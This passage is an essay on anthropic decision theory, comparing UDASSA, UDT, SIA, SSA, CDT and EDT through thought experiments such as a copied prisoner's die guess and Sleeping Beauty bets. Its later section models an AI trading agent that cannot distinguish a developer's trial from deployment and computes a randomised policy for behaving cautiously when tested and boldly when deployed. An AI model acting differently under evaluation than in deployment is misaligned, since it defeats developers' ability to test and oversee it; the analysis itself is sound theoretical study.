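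Carlsmith gives a similar example with copies. You wake once in room 1 and once in room 2 without remembering the other waking, and each time you can accept a deal that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2. With the weights from his numbered rooms, you are 75 per cent confident of being in room 1. The deal then looks worth 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5, so you accept, but the two wakings together always lose $40. Carlsmith stipulates that neither waking cares about the other, which rules out the simplest reply. However, he does not believe he would walk out of room 1 three times out of four. UDT rejects the deal if the agent cares about the total payoff across both wakings.

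Under UDT, whether thickness matters depends on the agent's utility function. In the earlier example, the keeper offers the agent a move to the thin computer or a coin toss that may end the simulation. If the agent's utility function counts a running mind once, whatever it runs on, the agent loses nothing by moving, while the toss loses half of what it values there in expectation. If the function instead counts minds in proportion to the thickness of their computers, the weights measure how much the agent cares about each mind, and the agent is indifferent between the two options, as it would be under UDASSA.

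## A copied prisoner who must guess a die roll

In the trades over the thinning computer and the deal in the two rooms, the instance that made the bet also received the payoff. Wei Dai's main case against UDASSA is about instances that bet on somebody else's behalf. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Wei Dai (2007) supposes that a mad scientist has scanned your brain, destroying it in the process, and now runs you as a simulation with no hope of escape. The scientist will support your spouse and children if you correctly guess whether he has rolled a 0 on a fair ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9. If he has, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. All the simulations are identical and deterministic, so all 91 instances give the same answer, which is also the answer a single instance would give after any other roll.

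### Three calculations

The ten possible rolls correspond to ten worlds with equal prior probability. The world where the die shows 0 contains 91 instances and the other nine contain one each, for 100 in total. If you count every instance equally, you should be 91/100 confident that the die shows 0. SIA gives this answer, and so does UDASSA if every duplicate has a pointer as short as the original's.

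A reader of Dai's posts objected that a complexity prior would not give 0.91, because the pointer must also specify which of the 91 instances you are. That takes log₂ 91, or about 6.5 bits, so all 91 together weigh as much as one lone prisoner in another world, and the credence in 0 returns to 0.1, as under SSA. This result depends on the addresses, as it did for the simulations that shared a building. If the original keeps its short pointer and only the 90 duplicates share an address, the world with a 0 has twice the weight of any other, and the credence is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18.

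You can compare the policies without these figures. Your family gets support with probability 0.1 if your policy is to answer "yes, it shows 0" and with probability 0.9 if it is to answer "no", so you should answer "no".

Now suppose that, instead of supporting the family, the scientist gives each instance that guesses correctly an hour in a pleasant simulated garden, and you want as many of these hours as possible. The die, the duplicates and what you know about where you might be stay the same. A policy of "yes" yields 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 hours on average and a policy of "no" yields 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the best answer is now "yes".

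| How the prisoner decides | Family supported once | Each instance rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.91 in a 0, guesses the likelier outcome | yes | yes |
| Credence of 0.1 in a 0, guesses the likelier outcome | no | no |
| Compares policies | no | yes |

The complexity prior gives the right answer in the original case, but for a reason unrelated to the family, and it gives the wrong answer when the reward changes. If the prisoner simply guesses whatever is likelier, no single credence gives the right answer in both cases. Suppose the scientist offers both rewards, and supporting the family is worth F garden hours. Then "yes" is worth 0.1(F + 91) and "no" is worth 0.9(F + 1), so "no" is better when F is above 10.25.

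A prisoner who starts from a credence can still reach the right answers by carefully calculating what each answer is worth. Suppose the scientist decides about the family by checking one instance chosen at random. If you use CDT with a credence of 0.91, you reason that after a 0 there is a 1 in 91 chance that he checks your answer. "Yes" is then worth 0.91/91 = 0.01 and "no" is worth 0.09, the same nine-to-one ratio as in the policy calculation. If you use EDT with a credence of 0.1, you count 91 garden hours for a correct "yes".

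### Why Dai gave up UDASSA

Dai would answer "no", because his family would then have support in nine times as many universes. The number of copies in each universe doesn't affect the outcome he cares about. He takes this as an argument against the "ASSA" half of UDASSA, the random draw. He thinks a decision should depend on the measure of the outcomes it affects, not on the measure of the person deciding. The assumption seems natural, he says, because nobody has been able to copy a mind, so the two measures have always been proportional and people could use either one.

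His second argument is against the universal distribution. The distribution depends on the choice of a universal machine, which is a familiar problem, and it covers only what a computer can generate, which is a small part of mathematics. Unless you are sure that noncomputable structures do not exist, Dai argues, you need a measure that gives them some weight. He tried defining one by the length of a structure's description in set theory, but he had to choose a set theory and could not rule out things that no set describes. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, recalls a related question that Dai once asked about aliens who had always proved trustworthy and who told us they owned a device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. No computable universe contains such a device, so someone using the universal prior would have to give the aliens' claim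 a probability of zero. Dai worried that people would program UDASSA into an AI, which would then keep assuming that the universe is computable, whatever it observed.

The two arguments fit together because, if you are not a random draw, you don't need an objective measure to draw from, and the weights can instead express how much you care about different outcomes. Dai had been questioning the role of measure for some years. In *relevance of the real measure* (2001), he described two universes with measures 0.9 and 0.1, identical until an experiment comes out differently in each, and asked whether you should accept an even bet on the result in the larger one. The standard answer is yes, but he doubted that it was so simple. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai later told Christiano that UDASSA had been his main approach to such problems until he gave it up for UDT. The page suggests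 the die case as one where the two theories lead to different decisions.

Some readers defended the credence of 0.91. One replied that it may be correct, as long as you remember that the scientist pays your family once per universe, not once per copy. Another pointed out that the scientist and the family should give a 0 only a 10 per cent chance, and thought different people could correctly hold different credences about the same die. On this view, the prisoner is in a cruel position because "yes" helps the family in most of the places where the prisoner might be, but in few of the places where the family might be.

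This works as a defence of the credence, since 91 of the 100 instances would see a 0 if the scientist showed everyone the die after the guess. But it gives up the usual connection between how likely you think something is and how you should bet on it. The die case therefore shows that the prisoner can choose well without the 0.91 credence and will choose badly by relying on it alone, but it does not show that the credence is false.

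### A game against the complexity prior

In the die case, the mistake is letting 90 duplicates add weight to their world. The LessWrong post *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* describes a game in which an agent loses by refusing to let duplicates add weight. Solomonoff induction is prediction with the universal prior, and the presumptuous philosopher favours whichever theory contains more observers.

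Omega, a powerful being who appears in many of the forum's thought experiments, tosses a fair coin to decide whether to copy you. If it does, specifying which copy you are takes one more bit under the complexity prior. You therefore have a credence of 1/2 that you were not copied and 1/4 for each of the two copies you might be. Later, Omega shoots one of the copies, chosen by a fixed rule, without telling the survivor that there was another. According to the post, the extra bit is no longer necessary, so the credences become 1/2 for the uncopied agent and 1/2 for the survivor. Omega offers three deals with chocolate bars as the stakes.

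| Deal | Uncopied agent | Copy that Omega shoots | Surviving copy | Expected gain by the agent's credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, after the copying | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 | +0.05 |
| Second, before the shooting | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.125 |
| Third, after the shooting | −2 | none | +2.1 | +0.05 |
| All three | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 | |

The three deals together leave both copies worse off and the uncopied agent no better off, even though each deal looks good when Omega offers it. An agent that compares policies and adds up chocolate across copies rejects the first deal, which is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 3.8 = −0.9, and accepts the other two. An agent that uses SIA gives each of the three possible instances a credence of 1/3 before the shooting, and also rejects the first deal.

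One commenter argued that the post gets the credences after the shooting wrong. Each hypothesis in Solomonoff induction describes a whole history of experiences, and in some of these histories the agent is shot. Being alive afterwards rules those out, so the remaining credences of 1/2 and 1/4 rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. The third deal is then worth −2 × 2/3 + 2.1 × 1/3, or about −0.63, and the agent turns it down. The post's author found this reasonable but asked what happens if the pointer is a property, such as "the person with this history". Once only one living person fits that description, the pointer no longer needs an extra bit. Another commenter answered that the copy Omega shot still exists at an earlier place in spacetime, so a search through all of spacetime would still find two people. If pointers are coordinates instead, the two copies add weight from the start, and the agent rejects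 the first deal.

The agent loses chocolate because its pointer gets shorter even though it learns nothing. The thinning computer example exposed the same weakness in this way of measuring pointers, so the game is a good argument against the measure but does not refute complexity priors in general. Another objection was that Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction, and that the game works only if we assume something about how much each instance cares about the others. This seems right, and it applies to the die case as well, because in both examples the conclusion about credences depends on an assumption about what the agent values.

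### Reading the universal prior as a measure of care

Dai's later work suggests a way to keep the universal prior without the random draw. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), he considers four things that the weights on possible worlds could mean:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in.
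- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real they are.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much you care about each.

Each reading is partly arbitrary. A prior that represents complete ignorance should contain no information, but a universal prior contains information about which universal machine it uses, and no evidence could have supplied that information. Dai leans towards the fourth reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admits that this adds another hard problem about values, which we may never solve.

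With this reading, an agent can put the universal prior inside UDT. It chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) · Σ cᵢ · uᵢ(π), summed over worlds w and over the individuals i in each world,

where uᵢ is how well things go for individual i and cᵢ is how much the agent cares about that individual. A UDASSA-like agent lets both P(w) and cᵢ fall with description length. In the original die case, the only individuals who gain are the family, whose pointers are the same in all ten worlds. The 6.5 bits that it takes to specify a copy never enter the calculation, and the agent answers "no". This would still be true if each duplicate had a short pointer of its own. The weights now belong to the people who benefit from the decision, whereas in UDASSA they belonged to the person making it.

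The weights do matter when the scientist rewards each instance. If every instance has a weight of 1, "yes" beats "no" by 9.1 to 0.9. If each of the 91 instances has a weight of 1/91, "yes" is worth 0.1 and the agent answers "no". This prisoner is right about the die and the number of duplicates, but doesn't value 91 identical hours in the garden much more than one.

This agent also avoids losing the chocolate game if its weights stay fixed. Suppose it gives each copy half the weight of an uncopied agent and doesn't change this when one copy dies. It accepts the first two deals but declines the third, which is worth ½ × (−2) + ½ × ½ × 2.1, or about −0.48. An agent that doubled the survivor's weight after the shooting would lose as the original player did. Interpreting the weights as how much the agent cares about each copy therefore helps only if the agent sets them in advance, as UDT requires.

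If the weights are values, it is also unclear why they should follow program length exactly. Dai has remarked that human values are complicated, so a measure of care need not be as simple as possible. Someone might care equally about a copy in a building full of copies and a copy alone in a building. The universal prior would then be one of many possible sets of values, and its mathematical elegance would be a weak reason to adopt it. *PSA*, a later forum post, describes a slow, two-decade debate between an objective simplicity prior and a "caring measure". It names both Christiano and Dai as proponents of the second, although Christiano had argued for UDASSA in 2011.

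### How values imitate credences

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory*, a version of UDT for agents that may have copies, shows how far differences in values can replace differences in credence. The agent uses only the probabilities that an outsider would assign to each world. It looks for a *self-confirming linking*, a restriction on what two agents can jointly do that becomes true if both believe it. For identical copies, "we will both make the same choice" is self-confirming, but "we will make opposite choices" is not, because copies that believed it would still reason identically and choose the same thing. The agent then assumes the linking and maximises its expected utility.

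Armstrong applies this to a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which a machine creates one agent after heads and two after tails. The two possible agents are Beauty and Snow White, and after heads each is equally likely to be the one created. Every agent can pay x for a coupon that pays 1 after tails. The table shows how buying the coupon turns out from Beauty's point of view.

| What Beauty values | Heads, only Beauty exists (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Buys if x is below |
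|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total winnings | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Everyone's average winnings | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Her own, with identity fixed by the body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Her own, with identity fixed by psychology | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

Causal agents paid the same two prices for Beauty's ticket, 2/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA, but here all four agents assign the same probabilities to the worlds and differ only in their values. The two selfish agents disagree about the case in which only Snow White exists. If identity depends on the body, Beauty doesn't exist in that case and can't lose anything, but if it depends on psychology, whoever exists counts as her, because there is no second copy to distinguish from her. Armstrong infers that selfishness is not a stable idea, and that agents who can change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

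The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's garden hours. An agent that values the total hours says "yes", and one that values the average says "no", because 91 correct guesses count for no more than one in an average.

These results also explain an old difficulty with SSA, which treats an agent as a random member of some group of observers, its *reference class*. SSA's credences depend on who is in the class, and there is no obvious rule for deciding who belongs. Armstrong finds the same effect in an agent that values average welfare across its copies and some bystanders. The most it will pay for the coupon is 1/2 with no bystanders and, by his formula, about 0.64 with eight, approaching 2/3 as the number grows. Choosing a reference class then looks like choosing whom to include in the average.

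An agent that values the average can bet as if it accepted the Doomsday Argument. Suppose two independent events, X and Y, each have a probability of 1/2, and X would ensure humanity's survival. The population will be 1,000 if X happens and 100 if it does not. The agent chooses between a coupon that pays 1 on X and one that pays 1 on Y. The X coupon is worth ½ × 1/1,000 = 0.0005. The Y coupon is worth ½ × (½ × 1/1,000 + ½ × 1/100) = 0.00275, because it can pay out in the smaller population, where it raises the average by more. The agent therefore values the Y coupon more than five times as much, as if it thought survival unlikely, although it considers the two events equally probable.

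Armstrong treats the Presumptuous Philosopher the same way. Suppose there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. A philosopher who is selfish in the psychological sense, caring only about his own winnings, bets on the two theories at even odds. One who wants to maximise everyone's total winnings accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one in favour of the larger universe, because a win there goes to a trillion trillion people. Armstrong thinks this removes the paradox, since the second philosopher's apparent confidence reflects concern for other people. But that philosopher would still bet against strong experimental evidence. Armstrong concedes that this behaviour is as counterintuitive as maximising expected utility when tiny probabilities come with enormous payoffs.

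An agent's values can also lead to betting odds that match neither rule. In an example from Matolcsi, Beauty chooses at each waking between two bets. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the other gives her a piece if a random number generator gives a number below p. Suppose she thinks that eating identical chocolate twice and forgetting both times is worth no more than eating it once. Betting on heads gives her chocolate with probability 1/2. Betting on the generator gives her at least one piece with probability ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²), so the two bets are equally good when p is about 0.382. If betting odds define probabilities, that is her probability of heads. If she instead thinks two pieces are exactly twice as good as one, her probability is 1/3. Matolcsi thinks the true value of two pieces is somewhere in between, and concludes that probability is not the right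 concept for such questions.

### A question of fact or a matter of taste

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) gives the philosophical argument for treating self-locating credences as measures of care, but only when the uncertainty is *purely* self-locating, meaning that you know everything about the world and are unsure only which of several identical observers you are. No physical process puts you into one of those observers, so a credence about which one you are can't be right in the way that a credence about the time can be when you wake without an alarm. Your uncertainty about the time is only superficially about your location, because you wake at different times in different possible worlds and a biological process settles which of those worlds is actual.

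Adlam's argument begins with betting. Suppose identical observers all follow a betting strategy S, observer i then wins W(i), and the goal is to maximise Σ cᵢW(i) for some weights cᵢ. The best strategy is the one an agent would choose if its credence in being observer i were cᵢ divided by the sum of the weights. Once you have decided how much each observer's winnings matter, you can calculate the credences, and no experiment could improve them. With ordinary probabilities, you still need evidence after choosing a goal. To maximise your winnings over a thousand rolls of a die, for example, you have to find out whether the die is fair.

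In one of Adlam's examples, a scientist makes five copies of you, assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and keeds them in comas for a year, feeding each in proportion to its number. When they wake, each bets on which number it has before it can notice its size. If the goal is the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, since two of them will be right. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should all bet on 10, provided that copy 10 weighs more than the two copies numbered 1 combined. Valuing people by mass is odd, but Adlam argues that it violates no rule of rationality. Her more natural example is Boltzmann brains, which would disintegrate before they could enjoy their winnings, so it is reasonable to ignore them when placing a bet.

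Adlam argues that repeating the experiment would not show which credences work, because if we could follow one observer through several trials, we could identify her by her past results, and the uncertainty would no longer be pure. She also denies that reason requires equal credence in being each observer. A principle that every face of a die deserves equal credence would be wrong for a loaded die. We discover that a die is loaded by studying how it falls, but pure self-location involves nothing like a throw that we could study. She therefore thinks the simulation argument should have a more modest conclusion, that you should assign a high credence to being simulated *if* you care equally about all your identical copies.

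Adlam's argument leaves the dispute about the die open, because the prisoner is unsure both which world is actual and which instance he is, and she sets such mixed cases aside. She suggests that there may be a right way to distribute credence over whole worlds, and that we can then divide each world's share among its observers as we like. This would keep the credence in a 0 at 0.1 and let the prisoner divide it freely among the 91 instances. But a follower of SIA would say that the number of instances should affect the world's share, and her argument about dividing credence within a single world does not refute that.

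One worry about all these proposals is that they turn a factual question into a matter of taste. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked whether a creationist and a rational atheist would then differ only in taste, since there are possible worlds with a god in them. He added that if no set of weights is more correct than another, he would rather have a "wishful thinking" prior, which favours worlds where everything turns out as he would like. Matolcsi similarly objects that if someone claimed a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot was standing in the next room, he would not treat the claim like a preference for vanilla ice cream.

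Dai replied that thinking something does not make it so, even on his view. Given your weights, some decisions are better than others, and you cannot change what you care about just because different values would be easier to satisfy. He asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds were real, would put all his money into lottery tickets for the sake of the worlds in which he wins. If not, the commenter already cares more about simple and orderly worlds. The commenter called this a good point, but said that wishing had never worked for him and that he took this as evidence about which world he was in. The care reading has trouble explaining why most people, like the commenter, think their past experience is evidence about the world and not only about what they value.

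This objection has less force against Adlam's version, which doesn't change credences about which possible world is actual. Bigfoot is next door in some possible worlds and not in others, so anyone who claims a 50 per cent chance can still be wrong. But the objection still has some force because Adlam counts an entire multiverse as one possible world. If universes with different histories all exist, the question of which one you live in is purely self-locating too. Some of them contain a Bigfoot next door and an observer with exactly your memories, and on her view only your own priorities determine how much credence to give to being that observer.

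## An AI system that cannot tell its trial from its deployment

In the case of the copied prisoner, the die roll determined how many instances there were, and the prisoner could not change that number. But when a developer tests an AI system in a simulation before deploying it, the system's behaviour in the test can determine whether there will be a second run. Game theorists have studied a problem with this structure since the 1990s, with a forgetful driver in place of the AI system.

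Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). When he reaches an exit, he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. They call this condition *absentmindedness*, in which a single course of events can bring the decision maker to the same choice twice and he cannot tell the two occasions apart.

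In a variant of the driver's problem, a trading agent starts every run with no memory of earlier ones. Its first run is a trial in a simulated market. If it trades boldly, the developer rejects it and the payoff is 0. If it trades cautiously, the developer deploys it in the real market, where it observes exactly what it did in the trial. In deployment, bold trading has a payoff of 4 and cautious trading has a payoff of 1. In both runs, only the final payoff matters to the agent.

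### The best policy before the trial

The agent would like to be cautious in the trial and bold in deployment, but it cannot do different things on the same observation on purpose. If it is always bold, it gets 0, and if it is always cautious, it gets 1. It can do better by choosing at random. If it is cautious with probability p in each run, the expected payoff is

EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

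The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to be cautious with probability 2/3, which has an expected value of 4/3, or about 1.33. Tossing a fair coin in each run would have an expected value of 1.25.

Each run needs its own random draw. If the random number generator starts from the same seed both times, both runs do the same thing, and the agent can only average the payoffs of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that fresh randomness can beat every deterministic policy only when there is absentmindedness. They also mention an older interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members share interests and follow the same standing instructions. This interpretation fits an AI system better than the story about the driver, since two runs of a program may share nothing but the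 program, and neither has forgotten anything.

### Changing the plan during a run

Suppose the agent cannot randomise and plans always to be cautious. During a run, it knows that it will go through both the trial and deployment, so it gives each a credence of 1/2. Bold trading now looks worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 it expects from its plan, so it wants to drop the plan, although its preferences haven't changed and it knew in advance that it would be in this situation. If it then reflects that it would have been bold in the trial too, it must conclude that this is the trial and that it should be cautious after all.

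Randomising does not remove the conflict. Under the policy p = 2/3, every trial is a run and two trials in three lead to a second run, so 3/5 of all runs are trials. SIA gives the agent this figure as its credence in being in the trial. Suppose it now looks for the best probability q of being cautious from here on, both in this run and in any that follows. The expected payoff is

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q),

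which is highest at q = 1/3. The change looks worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. The only policy that an agent reasoning this way would not want to change is to be cautious with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 before the trial.

This calculation counts deployment twice. A change to the policy in deployment affects the first term, where the agent is in the trial and will be deployed later, and again the second term, where it is already deployed. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a repair in which each run treats the policy of the other as fixed and asks only what it should do itself. This is how a CDT agent reasons. If it is bold now, its expected payoff is

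3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.

If it is cautious, a trial leads to a deployment run that is cautious with probability 2/3, and the expected payoff is

3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The agent is indifferent between being cautious and being bold, so it has no reason to depart from the plan. This indifference supports being cautious exactly two times in three, because the two acts are equally good only under that policy. If the agent were cautious more often, being bold would look better, and if it were cautious less often, being cautious would look better.

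Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning intuitive and neither universally valid. They have no firm view about the paradox, although they think the agent should obviously keep to its ex ante plan. They also suggest that expected utility may be the wrong tool, because the standard theory assumes that the state of the world does not depend on the act. That assumption fails here, since "this is deployment" can be true only if the agent was cautious earlier. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ, but without paradox or inconsistency. This seems right for two runs of one program. The agent goes wrong only if it counts the effect of its policy on deployment in both places.

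### Charging one bit for a second run

A complexity prior can give a different credence. If the agent is bold in the trial, there is only one run, and nothing more is needed to say which run it is. If it is cautious, there are two runs, and saying which one it is takes one bit, so each has half the weight of that course of events. Under the policy p = 2/3, the credence in being in the trial is then

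1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

SSA gives the same answer, and so does an alternative definition of consistent beliefs that Piccione and Rubinstein also find reasonable. But they point out that someone with such beliefs can lose money. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a person makes a decision once or twice, and each time the person is offered a bet that gains $1.10 if there is only one decision and loses $1 if there are two. With a credence of 1/2 in each, the person always accepts and loses an average of $0.45 per run of the experiment.

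The trading agent's loss is smaller. With a credence of 2/3 in the trial, CDT values being bold at 1/3 × 4, or about 1.33, and being cautious at 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1, or about 1.67. The agent therefore becomes more cautious, until the two acts are equally good again at

p = (13 − √73)/6 ≈ 0.743.

This policy is worth about 1.316, only about 1.3 per cent less than the optimum.

The error can be much larger if the runs have separate pointers of different lengths. Suppose the pointer to the trial is d bits longer than the pointer to deployment, because it must also decode a simulation. A CDT agent with these weights settles on

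p = 4 / (3(1 + 2^d)).

If d is 0, the agent finds the optimum. One extra bit lowers p to 4/9, and ten extra bits lower it to about 0.0013, which gives a payoff of only about 0.005. The agent then passes fewer than two trials in a thousand, but it still gives a credence of 4/7 to being deployed because the few deployments that follow have so much weight. A policy's final payoff doesn't depend on the length of the pointers, so an agent that compares policies by that payoff can ignore pointer length.

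### Matching a credence rule to a decision theory

SSA does give the optimal p if the agent uses EDT. An EDT agent treats its choice of p as evidence that the other run has the same p, so it considers three possible histories. It is bold in the trial with probability 1 − p, for a payoff of 0. It is cautious and then bold with probability p(1 − p), for a payoff of 4, and cautious twice with probability p², for a payoff of 1. SSA splits the probability of each of the last two histories between the trial and deployment, but each history has the same payoff whichever run the agent is in. The split therefore doesn't change the expected payoff, which is 4p − 3p², the same as before the trial.

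With SIA, the EDT agent counts both runs in full and maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) instead. The table shows the result of each combination.

| Credence rule | Decision theory | Probability of being cautious | Worth before the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | CDT | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| SSA | CDT | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| SIA | EDT | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| SSA | EDT | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| none needed | UDT | 0.667 | 1.333 |

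The two combinations that match UDT also gave the right price for Sleeping Beauty's ticket. The philosopher Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that this pairing holds more generally. She used both bets that guarantee a loss and rules for scoring the accuracy of credences to conclude that followers of EDT should say Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, and followers of CDT should say 1/3. On learning that it is Monday, the SSA follower raises her credence in heads to 2/3, but the halfers in Briggs's account stay at 1/2 because they count only instances with exactly the agent's present evidence.

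The pairing shows which credences lead to good choices with each decision theory. It does not show that the fraction of runs that are trials changes with the agent's decision theory. Someone who thinks credences should match frequencies could accept all the figures in the table and conclude that EDT needs a different way of counting payoffs.

### Why SIA suits a causal agent

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves a general result about the first row of the table. In her environments, one state leads to another until the process reaches a final state, which has some utility. In each earlier state, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. "Memoryless" means that the agent's policy depends only on its current observation. "Cartesian" means that the environment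 interacts with the agent only through these observations and actions, so a simulation of the agent must be a separate state in which it acts. The expected number of steps must be finite.

The theorem uses two quantities, both of which depend on the agent's policy π:

- F(s) is the expected number of times the agent is in state s.
- Q(s, a) is the expected utility if the agent takes action a in state s now and follows π afterwards.

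On observation o, SIA gives each state that produces o a credence proportional to F(s). A policy is consistent with CDT and SIA if every action it sometimes takes on o has the highest value of

Σ F(s) · Q(s, a), summed over the states s that produce o.

Taylor's theorem is that every policy with the highest expected utility, and therefore every UDT policy, meets this condition.

To prove it, suppose that an optimal policy sometimes takes action a on observation o, but that action b has a higher sum. Change the policy slightly so that on o the agent takes b instead of a with a small extra probability ε. Each visit to a state s that produces o then changes the expected utility by ε[Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]. The agent makes F(s) such visits on average, so the total change is

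ε Σ F(s)[Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)],

apart from terms in ε² and higher powers, which cover cases where the switch happens more than once. The sum is positive, and a small enough ε makes the other terms negligible. The new policy therefore has a higher expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that the old one was optimal.

The trading agent shows what the proof is doing. It is in the trial once and in deployment p times on average. Moving a little probability from bold to cautious changes the payoff at the rate of

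1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (1 − 4) = 4 − 6p,

which is the slope of the original curve. SIA's credences are the right weights for a CDT agent because they are proportional to how often a small change in policy takes effect. The proof never has to assume that they are also the right answer to the question "which run is this?". An opponent of SIA could use F(s) as bookkeeping and keep another number as a credence.

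A commenter on Taylor's post noted that Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a version of the theorem for finite decision problems. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also trace the result to them in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), and describe the setting as one where everything that depends on the agent's policy does so through exact copies of the agent.

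Taylor hoped the local condition would help with computation, because searching through whole policies for the best one is slow, and later work uses it for this purpose. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) applies learning algorithms to problems with all forms of forgetting, and handles absentmindedness by combining CDT with a compatible way of forming beliefs. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that every game with imperfect recall has a CDT equilibrium, so there is always such a policy to find.

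The values that CDT assigns along the way can be far from any payoff the agent could actually get. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes them as a first-order approximation, meaning they follow the tangent to the payoff curve at the current policy. Suppose the trading agent is always bold. CDT then assigns a value of 4 to being cautious now, since the agent must be in the trial and would be bold in deployment. But if the agent adopts caution as its policy, it is cautious both times and gets 1.

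### A bad policy that CDT and SIA accept

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. A commenter on the forum post *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) gave a counterexample with different payoffs. Being bold in the trial yields 1, being cautious and then bold yields 0, and being cautious twice yields 2, so the agent should always be cautious.

Suppose instead that the agent is always bold. It then never reaches deployment, so it is certain it is in the trial. If it were cautious just this once, the deployed run would still be bold, and the payoff would be 0 rather than 1, so under CDT it should stay bold. The commenter thought this reasoning was obviously crazy, because whatever convinces the agent to be cautious in the trial would also convince it in deployment.

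A third policy, being cautious a quarter of the time, also satisfies the condition. An agent with this policy gives the trial a credence of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5. Being bold is then worth 4/5 × 1 = 0.8, and being cautious is worth 4/5 × (1/4 × 2) + 1/5 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent is indifferent, just as it was at the optimum in the original case. But the expected value with these payoffs is 1 − p + 2p², so this policy is worth only 0.875, the lowest value of any policy. It still satisfies the condition because the payoff curve is level at its lowest point. The condition requires only that the curve be level at the agent's policy, or that the agent be at the end of its range with no gain from moving back.

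An agent that uses CDT with SIA therefore needs something else to reach the best policy. Taylor describes UDT as CDT with SIA plus some way to ensure that the result is the best overall. An agent that uses EDT with SSA already avoids the mistake here, because it compares the full value of every p and chooses p = 1.

### Evidence from other observations

In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld argued that EDT with SSA also accepts every ex ante optimal policy when there are several possible observations. Suppose an agent receives observation o and considers taking action a whenever it receives o, while keeping the rest of its policy the same. SSA divides the probability of each history by the number of times o occurs in it, and EDT cancels this division by adding up the payoff over all those occurrences. SSA also leaves out histories without o and divides everything by the probability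 that o occurs at least once. Neither step changes which action is best, because the agent can respond to o only after o occurs, so what it would do on o cannot affect that probability or the probability of any history without o. The agent therefore chooses the action with the highest ex ante value, given the rest of its policy.

The condition about the rest of the policy matters. If the experimenter pays only when the agent's two answers match, an agent whose policy is to take $10 whichever side of the coin it sees will keep that policy, because on seeing either side it assumes that its answer to the other is fixed.

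The original version of *CDT=EDT=UDT* treated CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA, and the first version of UDT as equivalent. After Wei Dai objected, a correction ranked them by how well they coordinate. CDT with SIA cannot coordinate even runs that share an observation. EDT with SSA can coordinate those runs, but not runs with different observations. Dai thought the first version of UDT could probably also handle some of those cases, but that others needed the later version, which chooses whole policies.

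Dai also questioned whether Oesterheld's calculation needed the credences, since the agent splits up the probability of each history and immediately adds it together again. Oesterheld agreed that the step had no mathematical purpose. He included it because people traditionally expect an EDT agent to have beliefs about its own location. This makes the match with UDT weaker evidence for SSA, because an agent could skip SSA and get the same answer.

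EDT with SSA has another weakness, which appears when an irrelevant detail distinguishes the runs. Take Sleeping Beauty's ticket that pays 1 after tails, and suppose the researchers turn on a red or a green light when she wakes. They choose the colour of the first light at random, and use the other colour if there is a second waking. Beauty sees red at some point after every toss that lands tails, but only after half of those that land heads. When she sees red, SSA therefore raises her credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3. Her situation under green would be a mirror image of this one, so if she uses EDT, she may take her choice as evidence of what she does under green as well. She then values buying at price x at

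2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x,

and buys at any price below 4/5. Without the lights she would have stopped at 2/3. An agent with SIA and CDT stops at 2/3 with or without them.

Oesterheld acknowledged that his result fails if the agent accounts for such connections between different observations, and cited an example by Vincent Conitzer. He proposed that the agent identify with everything perfectly correlated with it, even if the observations differ. Beauty's credence would then return to 1/2. This matters in practice for an AI system because two runs that are alike in every important way may still have different timestamps or serial numbers. Adding a random serial number to each run should not change how much risk the system takes when it trades.

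### What tests of current models can show

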